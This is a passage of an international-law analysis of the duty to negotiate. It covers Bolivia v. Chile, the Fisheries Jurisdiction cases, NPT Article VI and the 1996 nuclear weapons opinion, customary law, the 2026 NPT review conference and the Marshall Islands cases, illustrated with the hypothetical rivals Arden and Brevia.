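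Bolivia also cited eleven OAS General Assembly resolutions from 1979 to 1989, several of which urged the two countries to negotiate. Both parties accepted that such resolutions are not binding in themselves. Chile had helped draft one of them and three times had not opposed a consensus, but the Court held that this did not mean Chile had accepted their content as law. In 1979 Chile told the assembly that the resolution under discussion did not bind Chile "in any way", and in the same statement recalled its willingness to negotiate. On the Court's approach, these two positions are consistent.

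### Whether weak grounds add up

Bolivia finally argued that a century of documents and conduct could create a duty even if no single event had done so. One of Chile's lawyers summed up the reply as "0 + 0 + 0 = 0". The International Court of Justice agreed in substance, finding that since none of the grounds had created an obligation individually, considering them together could not change the result. *Trucco o Trato*, a Spanish-language article on the judgment, calls the way the Court rejected every one of Bolivia's claims draconian.

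All three dissenters thought the majority had paid too little attention to context. Daudet, the judge Bolivia had chosen for the case, replied that the sum was correct as mathematics but that international law is not arithmetic. When senior officials repeat an intention over many years, he wrote, it may become hard to distinguish from an obligation.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Robinson* (2018) makes a similar point about the word "willing". Chile had cited a 2013 White House statement that President Obama had long been willing to negotiate with Iran, which plainly did not bind the United States. Robinson answered that Obama's offer had been open for five years and the statement named no object for the talks, whereas access to the sea had been an issue between Bolivia and Chile for at least 114 years and Chile had always linked its willingness to negotiate to that issue.

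The dissenters' reply is most convincing as an argument about evidence. The Court was right that legal sources that create no duty individually do not create one together, since two documents that are not treaties do not become a treaty when combined. But pieces of evidence can support each other, so five ambiguous letters may together show what a government meant even if none of them would be enough alone. The Court's own test requires examining *all* the evidence, and its short passage on cumulative effect deals only with sources and does not really answer this argument.

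Even so, the record as a whole does not clearly favour Bolivia. In 1923 Chile's president told the press that "legally, we have no commitment towards Bolivia". In 1963 Chile rejected Bolivia's claim that the notes of 1950 were a commitment, and in 1979 it made its disclaimer at the OAS. These denials make Chile's repeated willingness to negotiate look much less like a promise.

The dissenters also disagreed about when Chile had bound itself. Daudet found a duty in the minutes of 1920, the notes of 1950 and the talks of 1975 to 1978. Salam dated it to the notes of 1950 and thought later events confirmed it. Robinson relied on a Chilean memorandum of 1961, Bolivia's reply to it, and joint declarations of 1975 and 1977. A Chilean minister could hardly have known which document had created the duty when even the three judges who believed in it disagreed about its origin.

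Salam thought a court should require only modest proof that a state intended to be bound, because a state that must negotiate keeps the right to disagree and so gives up little. Chile argued that the higher the stakes, the more obvious that intention must be. The Court did not expressly adopt either view. In a case about weapons, judges would probably lean towards Chile's, since governments guard their arsenals about as closely as their territory.

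Chile also warned that states would lose room for diplomacy if expressions of willingness to negotiate could bind them. Robinson was not persuaded, because the Court had previously found minutes and exchanges of letters to be binding without any harm to diplomacy. But those findings rested on commitments that the Court could identify in the documents. If a general offer of arms talks could itself create a duty to negotiate, some leaders would presumably stop making such offers, and rivals would lose an easy way to start talking.

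### Duties that arise from overlapping rights

Apart from the argument on the UN and OAS charters, Bolivia's case depended on what Chile had said or done. A duty to negotiate can also arise from two states' legal rights, even if neither has promised to negotiate.

In 1972 Iceland extended its exclusive fishing zone from 12 to 50 nautical miles, which would have shut British vessels out of waters where they had traditionally fished. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland) (Merits)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British vessels from the area between the two limits. It also held that the two states had to negotiate in good faith.

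The International Court of Justice (1974) derived the duty to negotiate from the nature of the parties' rights. Iceland had preferential rights because it was a coastal state exceptionally dependent on fishing. The United Kingdom had historic rights in the same waters, which Iceland's preferential rights did not extinguish. The Court applied the same reasoning to West Germany in a companion judgment, *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1974).

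Both states had a legal right to catch fish from the same stock, which needed conservation, so a larger catch for one could leave less for the other. The law recognised both rights but did not fix how many tonnes each state could take. Neither state was entitled to reconcile the two rights alone, so they had to negotiate.

Bolivia could not easily have used this reasoning. It had a strong interest in the coast, but it had recognised Chile's sovereignty there in 1904 and did not ask the Court to declare that it had a right to sovereign access.

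Rivals in an arms race are in some ways like the fishing states. If Arden adds a hundred missiles, Brevia becomes less secure, much as a large Icelandic catch leaves fewer fish for British crews. Neither can solve the problem alone. But Brevia's legal position is closer to Bolivia's than to Britain's. Arden and Brevia do not draw missiles from a common stock. Each is free to arm and does so in its own factories on its own territory. Brevia has an interest in Arden having fewer missiles, but under the rule in Nicaragua's case it has no right to this unless Arden has accepted a limit.

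Brevia might reply that it does have a relevant right, because international law protects it from the threat or use of force. This right would matter if Arden massed its missiles at the border and issued an ultimatum. It is much harder to apply to an ordinary build-up, since a state can acquire more weapons without threatening anyone. If feeling less secure were enough, states would have to negotiate over almost any weapon that alarmed a neighbour. They would then have little of the freedom the Court affirmed in 2018 to decide whether to negotiate.

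The comparison with fisheries works better where a weapon affects something that both states have a right to use. Suppose Arden tests anti-satellite missiles and leaves debris in orbits where Brevia also operates satellites. Brevia could argue that the two states have concurrent rights to use those orbits and must negotiate how to reconcile them, apart from any duty to prevent harm or to cooperate. This would extend the 1974 reasoning well beyond fishing, and a court might not accept it. Even if it did, the states would have to negotiate only about debris, and Arden could go on building missiles.

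## The duty to negotiate on nuclear weapons: Article VI and the 1996 opinion

Bolivia lost in 2018 because it could not show that Chile had bound itself to negotiate, but nearly every state has bound itself in writing to negotiate on nuclear weapons. Article VI of the NPT obliges each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Lawyers still disagree about whether the parties must reach an agreement or only try to, and about whether the duty extends to India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

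### Three subjects in one sentence

Article VI is a single sentence with three subjects for negotiation:

- effective measures relating to the end of the nuclear arms race "at an early date"
- effective measures relating to nuclear disarmament
- a treaty on "general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control"

Suppose Arden and Brevia are nuclear-weapon states in the NPT and have 1,000 warheads each. If they agree to stop at 1,000 and develop no new types, they end their arms race. If they dismantle all 2,000 warheads, they achieve nuclear disarmament, although each may keep its tanks and bombers. General and complete disarmament usually means that states give up all forces and weapons beyond what they need to keep order at home and to supply a UN force. Because it covers weapons of every kind, it is the part of Article VI that someone might try to extend to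 AI.

The words "at an early date" apply only to ending the arms race, and they describe the aim of the talks without setting a deadline. Arden does not breach Article VI merely because the race continues after ten years. But if Arden refused to discuss any limit that would take effect before 2060, it could hardly claim to be pursuing an early end to the race.

Article VI calls for a treaty only on general disarmament. "Effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament could include matching cuts that the two sides never write into a treaty, as long as they also pursue negotiations.

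The duty falls on "each of the Parties", including states that have never had a nuclear weapon. Christopher Ford, who later directed policy on weapons of mass destruction at the US National Security Council, argues in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) that if the United States is in breach, many other parties must be too, since few of them pursue talks on general disarmament. That is a fair reading of the text, but it does not excuse a state with thousands of warheads. Ford also accepts that there would be little point in nuclear disarmament talks between two states without nuclear weapons.

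### The bargain of the 1960s

The NPT began with an Irish resolution, adopted by the UN General Assembly in 1961, under which nuclear-armed states would promise not to pass on their weapons and other states would promise not to acquire any. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating forum that later became the Conference on Disarmament. The preamble expressed an intention to end the arms race, but according to *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015), a study of the negotiating records, the drafts contained nothing like Article VI.

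States without nuclear weapons were being asked not to acquire them while five others kept theirs, and many wanted something in return. India, Sweden and others proposed tying non-proliferation to a package of specific measures, such as a ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons, and cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom replied that a treaty on those terms would be impossible to negotiate.

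Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, accepted this. He told the committee that insisting on immediate disarmament measures would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of a treaty. In September 1967 he proposed that the parties undertake to pursue negotiations in good faith, which he called an "imperfect obligation". Mexico's text also listed specific objectives. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted the wording on good faith in a new draft of January 1968 but left out the list.

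According to Harries, Sweden then conceded that states could hardly legally bind themselves to reach agreement. It still proposed amendments to tighten the article. The committee settled the final wording on 11 March 1968. India refused to join the treaty.

The states without nuclear weapons did gain two ways to apply pressure. The treaty would initially last only 25 years, and its parties would hold conferences to review how it was working. British officials prepared to tell West Germany that the reviews would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear" powers. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so they can no longer threaten to let it lapse.

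This history counts against a strong reading of Article VI, because the negotiators considered a duty to take specific disarmament measures and rejected it. It is less clear whether they also rejected any duty to disarm eventually. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last". His remark was a political prediction, but it suggests that the nuclear powers took Article VI seriously.

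Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, goes further and argues in a 2011 book that the negotiations produced a contract in which disarmament was part of what was promised in return for non-proliferation. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, criticizes the book for using facts selectively. Joyner has good reason to say that the deal needed a promise on disarmament, and Harries agrees that without Article VI it might have been impossible to get enough states to sign. But that promise could have been essential to the deal even if it only committed states to try to disarm.

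### Why the Court turned to disarmament

In the 1990s the General Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court's answer, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), ends with a conclusion about the duty to negotiate, although the question did not mention negotiations or the NPT.

The Court could not fully answer the Assembly's question. The fourteen judges agreed that no rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and found by eleven votes to three that no rule prohibits it completely. They split seven to seven on whether such threat or use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, and the president's casting vote decided that it would. In the same clause, the Court left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when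 its very survival was at stake.

This uncertainty led the International Court of Justice (1996) to consider disarmament. In paragraph 98, it reasoned that if states kept disagreeing about the legal status of such deadly weapons, international law and the stability of the order it governs would suffer in the long run. Complete nuclear disarmament, which states had long promised, seemed to the Court the most appropriate way to end the disagreement. The Court then turned to Article VI because that article contains the promise.

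John Burroughs of the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, gave a fuller explanation at a conference in The Hague in July 2026 (Burroughs 2026, *Remarks of John Burroughs*). He said the judges in the majority were acutely aware of the danger but were not ready to declare it illegal to rely on nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack. On his account, negotiated disarmament offered a way to deal with the danger without ruling on deterrence. That is plausible, because the Court said in paragraph 96 that it could not ignore the policy of deterrence, which a considerable number of states had followed for many years.

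Ford objects that the Court should not have interpreted Article VI. At a minimum, he says, its remarks are *dicta*, comments on matters a court did not have to decide, which carry little weight as precedent. He also suggests that the Court may have exceeded its powers, because its Statute requires the requesting body to state the exact question it wants answered.

The suggestion about powers is weak. All fourteen judges, including a national of each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, voted for the conclusion on negotiations, and the General Assembly has repeatedly endorsed it since. The objection about *dicta* is stronger, and Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, raised it even though he had voted for the conclusion. The Court devoted only six short paragraphs to the subject, and the states before it had not argued at length about what Article VI requires, so its reasoning deserves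 less deference than it otherwise would.

### From conduct to "a precise result"

The central step is in paragraph 99, where the International Court of Justice quoted Article VI in full and stated that the obligation goes beyond "a mere obligation of conduct". It said that states have to "achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. In paragraph 100 the Court called this a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations".

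This departs from the advisory opinion on the Lithuanian railway, in which an obligation to negotiate did not imply an obligation to agree. The Court did not mention that precedent, discuss the negotiations of the 1960s, or explain how a promise to "pursue" negotiations becomes a promise to conclude them.

The opinion's next three paragraphs add general support. In paragraph 101 the Court recalled two unanimous General Assembly resolutions, from 1946 and 1954, on eliminating atomic weapons. In paragraph 102 it traced the principle of good faith through the UN Charter, the law of treaties and its own 1974 judgments on French nuclear tests. In paragraph 103 it cited a 1995 Security Council resolution that urged all states to negotiate as Article VI provides, and an NPT conference the same year that reaffirmed the importance of fulfilling the article.

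None of this shows that states must succeed in their negotiations. The resolutions show that states wanted disarmament and talks about it. Good faith governs how a state carries out an obligation, so it can require Arden to negotiate sincerely, but it does not turn a duty to negotiate into a duty to reach agreement.

Burroughs supplies some of the missing argument from the structure of the NPT. The treaty stops nuclear weapons from spreading to more states, and requires negotiations to end the arms race between states that already have them and then to eliminate the weapons. Since elimination is clearly the objective, he considers it reasonable to find an obligation of result. He also thinks that the judges' wish to prevent a nuclear war helped them reach that finding. He is probably right, but the fact that this danger gives states a reason to accept such an obligation does not prove that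 they accepted it in 1968.

### What the unanimous conclusion covers

The Court's final conclusion, paragraph 105(2)F, begins "There exists an obligation" and does not mention the NPT. Its wording differs from Article VI in several ways.

| | Article VI (1968) | Paragraph 105(2)F (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the nuclear arms race | Pursue negotiations on effective measures for an early end | Not mentioned |
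| Nuclear disarmament | Pursue negotiations on effective measures | Pursue negotiations and conclude them, under strict and effective international control |
| General and complete disarmament | Pursue negotiations on a treaty, under strict and effective international control | Not mentioned |
| Who owes the duty | Each party to the NPT | Not stated |

Article VI applies the phrase "strict and effective international control" to a treaty on general disarmament. The International Court of Justice applied it to nuclear disarmament and left general disarmament out of its conclusion. Burroughs infers that states must give up their nuclear weapons even if general disarmament has not been achieved. He points out that the Court noted earlier in the opinion that states usually outlaw weapons of mass destruction one kind at a time, as they did with biological and chemical weapons.

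Russia came close to the opposite position at the NPT conference of 2026, where it wanted nuclear disarmament "seamlessly integrated into the framework of general and complete disarmament". Ford finds some support for such a link in the treaty's preamble, where the parties said they wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons under a treaty on general disarmament. Burroughs has the stronger argument, because Article VI lists nuclear disarmament separately from general disarmament. The separate mention would add very little if nuclear disarmament had to wait for general disarmament.

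In paragraph 99, the Court quoted Article VI's words about the arms race but then described the obligation only in terms of disarmament, so it is unclear whether the obligation includes ending the race. Disarmament "in all its aspects" may include it, since states cannot eliminate their warheads while they keep adding to them. But they can *negotiate* about elimination while they keep adding, just as Arden built missiles during its talks with Brevia.

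Article VI requires NPT parties to negotiate an end to the arms race. The 1996 opinion does not establish that they must bring those negotiations to a conclusion, or that states outside the treaty have the same duty. The Marshall Islands later claimed that India had breached a customary duty to end the arms race at an early date. The Court dismissed the case in 2016 for lack of a legal dispute, without ruling on this claim.

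The Court also did not say which arms race Article VI refers to. In 1968, "the nuclear arms race" most obviously meant the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a narrow reader could say that this race is over. Ford reads the phrase more broadly. He argues that a duty to negotiate an end to nuclear arms races includes a duty to help stop new ones from starting, and uses this to press other states to act against the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes. If he is right, Article VI can apply before rivals have begun to race, though it is harder to base a case for enforcement on a promise to negotiate.

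Ford also notes that if the duty concerns only negotiation, a state that remains in a "spiraling arms race" still complies with Article VI as long as it seeks talks in good faith. Oddly, it technically might not comply if it ended the race by cutting its own arsenal without seeking talks. He would avoid that result by treating the subject as closed once the race has ended, which seems sensible.

### Must states succeed, or only try?

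Ford reads Article VI as a duty to try. He argues that the drafters chose the verb "pursue" although they wrote firm promises elsewhere in the treaty, such as the undertaking in Article II by states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The drafting history supports him, and so does a statement by Gerard Smith, a US negotiator, that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement" because nobody could predict how the talks would turn out.

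Ford also argues that an agreement needs at least two willing states. Suppose Arden makes honest offers for thirty years and Brevia rejects them all. If Article VI requires a concluded agreement, Arden must either accept whatever terms Brevia demands or be in breach because Brevia refused. Ford concludes that the Court's reading is "fundamentally incoherent" as a test of whether an individual state has complied.

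This is a good objection to a literal reading of "conclude". The Court could have answered it by saying that the parties owe the result together, and that a state is responsible only if its own conduct prevented the agreement. The Court did not say this, and its opinion gives no method for dividing responsibility among them.

A middle reading is that the "precise result" fixes the purpose of the talks. The parties may disagree about how and when to eliminate nuclear weapons, but they have already agreed on that goal, and no party may negotiate as though it were still open. On this reading, Arden complies if it offers a serious plan to reach zero, even if Brevia refuses. Arden is in breach if it will discuss ceilings but insists on keeping 200 warheads for ever. It is probably also in breach if it treats endless talks as a substitute for agreement.

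The middle reading gives some effect to the Court's words without making one state responsible for another's refusal. It also fits what the nuclear-weapon states have accepted politically. At the NPT review conference of 2000, they gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The same conference agreed on thirteen practical steps, including a continued moratorium on nuclear tests. Ford argues convincingly that the steps are not legally binding, because the conference did not present them as an agreed interpretation of Article VI. He still accepts that a state's efforts to carry them out can be evidence of good faith.

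Ford's reading and the middle reading may often lead to the same answer. Ford also requires a good-faith effort towards nuclear disarmament, so a state that had privately decided never to disarm would struggle to show compliance under either. The answers would differ if all the nuclear powers negotiated seriously for decades and still failed. No state would then be in breach on Ford's reading, but on the Court's literal wording at least one would be, although it is not clear which.

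In a debate with Ford hosted by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Joyner argued that the nuclear-weapon states were in breach because the talks so far had been about arms control, which is different from disarmament. This argument does not depend on a duty to succeed. In his remarks at the event, published as *Misinterpreting the NPT* (2011), Ford called Joyner's book the best legal case yet for its position but thought it was wrong on the key issues.

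Joyner distinguishes too sharply between arms control and disarmament. Article VI covers measures "relating to" nuclear disarmament, and a treaty that requires two states to scrap a third of their warheads surely relates to it. A treaty that only sets ceilings can still be a measure to end the arms race. But Joyner's criticism is strong if a nuclear-weapon state will only ever discuss reductions and not elimination.

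Ford also relies on the American record. By his figures, the US arsenal peaked at 32,500 weapons in 1967 and the Soviet arsenal at 36,300 in 1980, and both countries have since given up most of those weapons. Such large cuts are evidence that the two states were acting in good faith when they made them, but they are weaker evidence of good faith today for a state that made its cuts a generation ago and has now stopped.

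### Does the duty bind states outside the treaty?

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, and some parties have questioned whether that withdrawal was valid. States outside the treaty have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament only if customary international law imposes one.

The 1996 opinion can be read either way on whether the obligation to negotiate binds states outside the NPT. In paragraph 100 the International Court of Justice said that the obligation "formally concerns" the 182 states that were then parties to the treaty. "Formally" might mean that the obligation binds only those states, or it might suggest that in substance it extends further. The Court added that virtually the whole international community appeared to have been involved when the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolutions on nuclear disarmament,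 and that any realistic search for disarmament needs the co-operation of all states. In paragraph 103 it called the fulfilment of Article VI "an objective of vital importance to the whole of the international community", but an objective can be important to all states without being a legal duty for all of them.

Burroughs argues that a close reading of the opinion "virtually compels the conclusion" that the obligation is universal, although he acknowledges that the Court did not expressly say so. His best evidence may be the Court's final conclusion, which states that an obligation exists without limiting it to NPT parties. Judge Schwebel found the same wording troubling. He wrote in his own opinion that the conclusion stated the obvious if it covered only the parties, and would be a dubious ruling if it covered anyone else, since no state in the proceedings had argued for that. "Virtually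 compels" is too strong, because a court that meant to impose a new duty on four nuclear-armed states would normally have said so and explained why.

#### The case from UN resolutions

The Brazilian judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade made the fullest judicial argument for a customary duty twenty years later, when he dissented from the dismissal of the Marshall Islands' case against India. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2016), he finds *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice, mainly in decades of UN resolutions.

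Cançado Trindade gives particular weight to the resolutions that the General Assembly has adopted every year since 1996 to follow up the Court's opinion. The Assembly uses them to underline the Court's unanimous conclusion and to call on all states to fulfil the obligation promptly. Some paragraphs refer to the NPT and its parties, but others do not. He considers the references to all states deliberate and concludes that they point to a customary obligation "to negotiate and achieve nuclear disarmament".

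Cançado Trindade also cites two Security Council resolutions. In 1995 the Council urged "all States" to pursue the negotiations that Article VI provides for. In 2009 it called on NPT parties to pursue them and on "all other States to join in this endeavour". He takes this as a sign that the obligation falls on every UN member. But the 2009 wording could equally suggest that other states did not already owe the same duty, because the Council would have had less reason to invite them to join if they did. He is cautious about what the resolutions show, referring to the "gradual formation" of a customary obligation.

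The General Assembly's early resolutions have a similar weakness. In 1954 the Assembly agreed unanimously that "a further effort should be made" to reach agreement on a disarmament convention. A state can vote for such an effort because it thinks it wise, without believing that the law requires it. The resolutions since 1996 are better evidence because they refer to an obligation, but some states have voted against them from the start. The UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to the advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024) passed by 135 votes to 35, with 15 abstentions.

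The Assembly adopted the next resolution in the series on 1 December 2025. It again asked all states to report what they had done to carry out the resolution and achieve nuclear disarmament, according to a note that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026) sent to governments. Cançado Trindade treats such requests to all states as evidence of a general duty. But these are only requests, and a state that answers one does not thereby accept a legal obligation to disarm.

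#### India's reply, and the practice of nuclear-armed states

India told the Court in 2016 that the Marshall Islands had invented "an imaginary principle of parallel customary law". As Cançado Trindade records the argument, India said the obligation in Article VI could not have become customary law, because the parties to the NPT had never agreed on what it requires and, on the Marshall Islands' own account, had failed to comply with it for 45 years. Even if it had become customary law, India said, it could not bind a state that had persistently objected to the treaty and its obligations.

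This last point relies on a recognised exception, under which a state that openly and consistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming is not bound by it. India's objection to the NPT is well documented, but it is harder to show that India objected to a duty to negotiate disarmament. India told the Court that it was committed to a world without nuclear weapons and that it was the only nuclear-armed state that had both co-sponsored and voted for the follow-up resolutions. A UN record of an earlier draft, *Follow-up to the advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, lists India among the sponsors. India therefore supported resolutions that underlined an obligation while denying in court that it had one.

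The two positions can still be reconciled. A state can support a resolution without accepting its content as law, as the Court later held about Chile and OAS resolutions. India could also say that it favours a duty for all nuclear-armed states to negotiate together, but opposes one that obliges India to act while others keep larger arsenals. It told the Court that global disarmament needs the participation of all states and "cannot be litigated between two States".

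India's argument about practice is the strongest one against a customary duty. In the North Sea case of 1969, the Court held that a treaty rule can become custom, but only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform and includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament, those states surely include the nine that have nuclear weapons. Every state could be considered specially affected, since fallout from a nuclear war would cross borders, but practice that leaves out all the nuclear-armed states would still be a weak basis for a rule about giving the weapons up.

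All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away when other governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. That treaty bans the weapons outright, and 74 states had joined it by October 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine is among them. In December 2025 the General Assembly called on more states to join, by 119 votes to 45 with 12 abstentions. The nine could have preferred a different forum, so their absence does not prove that they reject every duty to negotiate, but it is not how states behave when they feel legally obliged to conclude such talks.

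The United States and Russia have negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons many times. But both are parties to the NPT, so these talks may show only that they were carrying out a treaty or pursuing their own interests. For custom, the conduct of the four states outside the treaty matters more, but it provides little evidence of a general practice of negotiating limits. India, Israel and Pakistan have made no agreement to reduce their nuclear weapons. North Korea agreed to abandon its weapons in a 2005 joint statement, at talks with five other states, but did not carry this out.

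Whether customary law requires states to negotiate nuclear disarmament depends partly on how customary law forms. Cançado Trindade believed that the common legal conviction of humanity comes from conscience and stands well above the will of individual states. If he is right, the refusal of nine governments matters little. Most courts, including the International Court of Justice in 1969, have required state practice as well as conviction. By that standard, the evidence for a customary duty to *conclude* nuclear disarmament talks is weak. The case for a customary duty to pursue them is stronger, since resolutions on that point have had broad support and India has endorsed the goal. But it is still unproven, because the states that would be bound have not clearly accepted such a duty as law.

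### Nuclear negotiations in 2026

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It expired in February 2026 and has no successor. The expiry does not breach Article VI, because a state may let a treaty end on the agreed date. But New START was the last treaty capping the two largest nuclear arsenals, so the question under Article VI is now whether the two states are pursuing another agreement.

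*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that at the conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026, Russia and China expressed regret that the United States had not taken up chances to negotiate a successor to New START. They urged the United States to consider a Russian proposal that Washington and Moscow respect the old limits for another year and explore a new agreement. The United States criticised China's nuclear build-up and said that it had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability and arms control because all five recognised nuclear-weapon states have responsibilities under Article VI. China's representative dismissed this proposal as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibility onto others.

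On the public record, it would be very difficult to prove bad faith against any of these governments by the clear and convincing evidence that the Court required in Greece's case. The United States has proposed talks, and it is right that Article VI binds every party. Russia has offered an interim limit. China can argue that states with far larger arsenals should make cuts first. A state can also refuse to join one set of talks without refusing to negotiate at all.

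Each position would be harder to defend if it never changed. If the United States accepts only talks that include China, and China accepts none until the United States has cut its arsenal, the two cannot negotiate while both conditions stand. Under the North Sea test, neither state may insist on its condition without contemplating any modification of it. Discussions of "strategic stability" can be useful, but they may not satisfy the duty to negotiate either, because they may cover hotlines and warning times without ever reaching limits on weapons.

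The conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus. He said a very important reason was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence and Iran refused to accept it.

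Article VI does not oblige the parties to agree on a conference document, and a dispute about Iran is weak evidence of whether the nuclear-weapon states are willing to disarm. The drafting of the text is better evidence. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their disagreements, worked together to remove commitments to specific actions that would reduce the number and importance of their nuclear weapons. Many other states wanted a commitment to resume arms control and disarmament negotiations urgently, but the final draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

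Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the lack of progress partly to the five states' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament and partly to the war with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) accuses the five of intransigence. These are political judgements, and a state does not break a promise by declining to repeat it in a conference text. Still, all five states have a duty to pursue negotiations, and they jointly resisted even a non-binding commitment to resume them. On the middle reading of Article VI, and perhaps on Ford's, this resistance is a worse sign than the expiry of New START.

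The next review conference, due in 2031, can debate whether the nuclear-weapon states have complied with Article VI, but it cannot give a binding ruling. The NPT also has no clause that refers disputes to the Court, so a party that wants a judgment on Article VI has to find another basis for the Court's jurisdiction.

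## When the duty arises and when a legal dispute exists

A party to the NPT that wants a judgment on Article VI needs both a basis for the Court's jurisdiction and a legal dispute with the state it sues. In 2016 the Marshall Islands lost its cases against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom because the Court found no such dispute. The duty to negotiate does not depend on a dispute, which is a condition only for bringing a case. A state can owe the duty for decades, and breach it, before anyone is in a position to sue.

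### Bound first, sued later

A treaty duty starts when the treaty enters into force for the state concerned. The United Kingdom ratified the NPT in November 1968 and has been bound by Article VI since the treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970. The Marshall Islands joined in January 1995 and has owed the same duty since then. Article VI does not make the duty conditional on a complaint.

A breach does not require a complaint either. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state acts wrongfully if its conduct breaches an obligation in force for it at the time. Article 43 requires an injured state to give notice of its claim, but the wrongful act has already happened by then.

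Suppose a treaty that obliges Arden and Brevia to negotiate a cap on missiles enters into force in January 2020. Arden ignores every date Brevia proposes for talks. By 2023 Arden has probably breached the treaty, but Brevia has made no legal claim that a court could decide. In 2024 Brevia states in a note to Arden that the refusal is unlawful. Arden denies it, so the two states now have a legal dispute. If the Court has jurisdiction over the whole period, it can find that Arden has been in breach since 2020. Waiting was still risky for Brevia, because Arden could argue that Brevia had given up the claim by staying silent.

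The duty to negotiate under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can apply before a legal dispute exists. When the duty arises and when a dispute exists are easy to confuse because a different duty, to settle disputes peacefully under Article 33 of the UN Charter and custom, applies only once there is a dispute.

### A dispute or a "situation"

Article 34 of the UN Charter distinguishes a dispute from a situation that "might lead to international friction or give rise to a dispute". The Security Council may investigate either one, and under Article 35 any UN member may bring either one to the Council or the General Assembly.

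The distinction between a dispute and a situation matters for voting in the Security Council. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but does not expressly require the same of states involved in a situation.

A legal dispute exists only if one party makes a claim that the other positively opposes. The International Court of Justice held this in *South West Africa*, a 1962 judgment about South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia, and added that conflicting interests are not enough. Its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, had defined a dispute more broadly in 1924, as a disagreement on law or fact or a "conflict of legal views or of interests". Taken literally, that definition could cover any arms race, since each side has an interest in the other having fewer weapons.

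In an arms race, states do not usually claim that their rivals are breaking the law. Before 1914, British ministers saw the growing German fleet as a danger to Britain, but they did not argue that Germany was acting illegally by building it. Because the Court affirmed in 1986 that states are free to arm, a state threatened by a rival's weapons usually has little legal basis for a claim. In the language of Article 34, the race is a situation that might give rise to a dispute.

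A dispute can still arise during an arms race. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking a 1987 treaty between them by testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. This was a dispute about whether a particular state had broken a particular obligation, although no court heard it.

States can also agree to negotiate about a situation. The parties to the NPT did so in Article VI, which makes the nuclear arms race a subject for negotiation even if no party has accused another of anything. States could do the same in a treaty on a different technology.

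### Nine applications from the Marshall Islands

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States repeatedly tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a group of Pacific islands that it administered for the UN from 1947. The Marshall Islands joined the UN in 1991 and filed its applications against the nine nuclear-armed states on 24 April 2014. Only those against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom became cases.

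The Marshall Islands brought six claims against the United Kingdom at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The first two were that the United Kingdom had breached Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by failing to pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament, and by improving its nuclear forces and keeping them indefinitely instead of pursuing negotiations to end the arms race. The next two made the same complaints under customary law. The last two were that modernising the weapons without negotiating was bad faith, and that the United Kingdom had effectively prevented most non-nuclear states from doing their own part under Article VI. The Marshall Islands asked the Court to order the United Kingdom to comply within a year, if necessary by starting talks itself on a disarmament convention.

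India and Pakistan are not parties to the NPT, so the Marshall Islands based its claims against them on customary law alone. It complained about the "quantitative build-up" and "qualitative improvement" of Pakistan's arsenal (ICJ, 2016). It also accused Pakistan of blocking negotiations on a treaty to stop the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear warheads.

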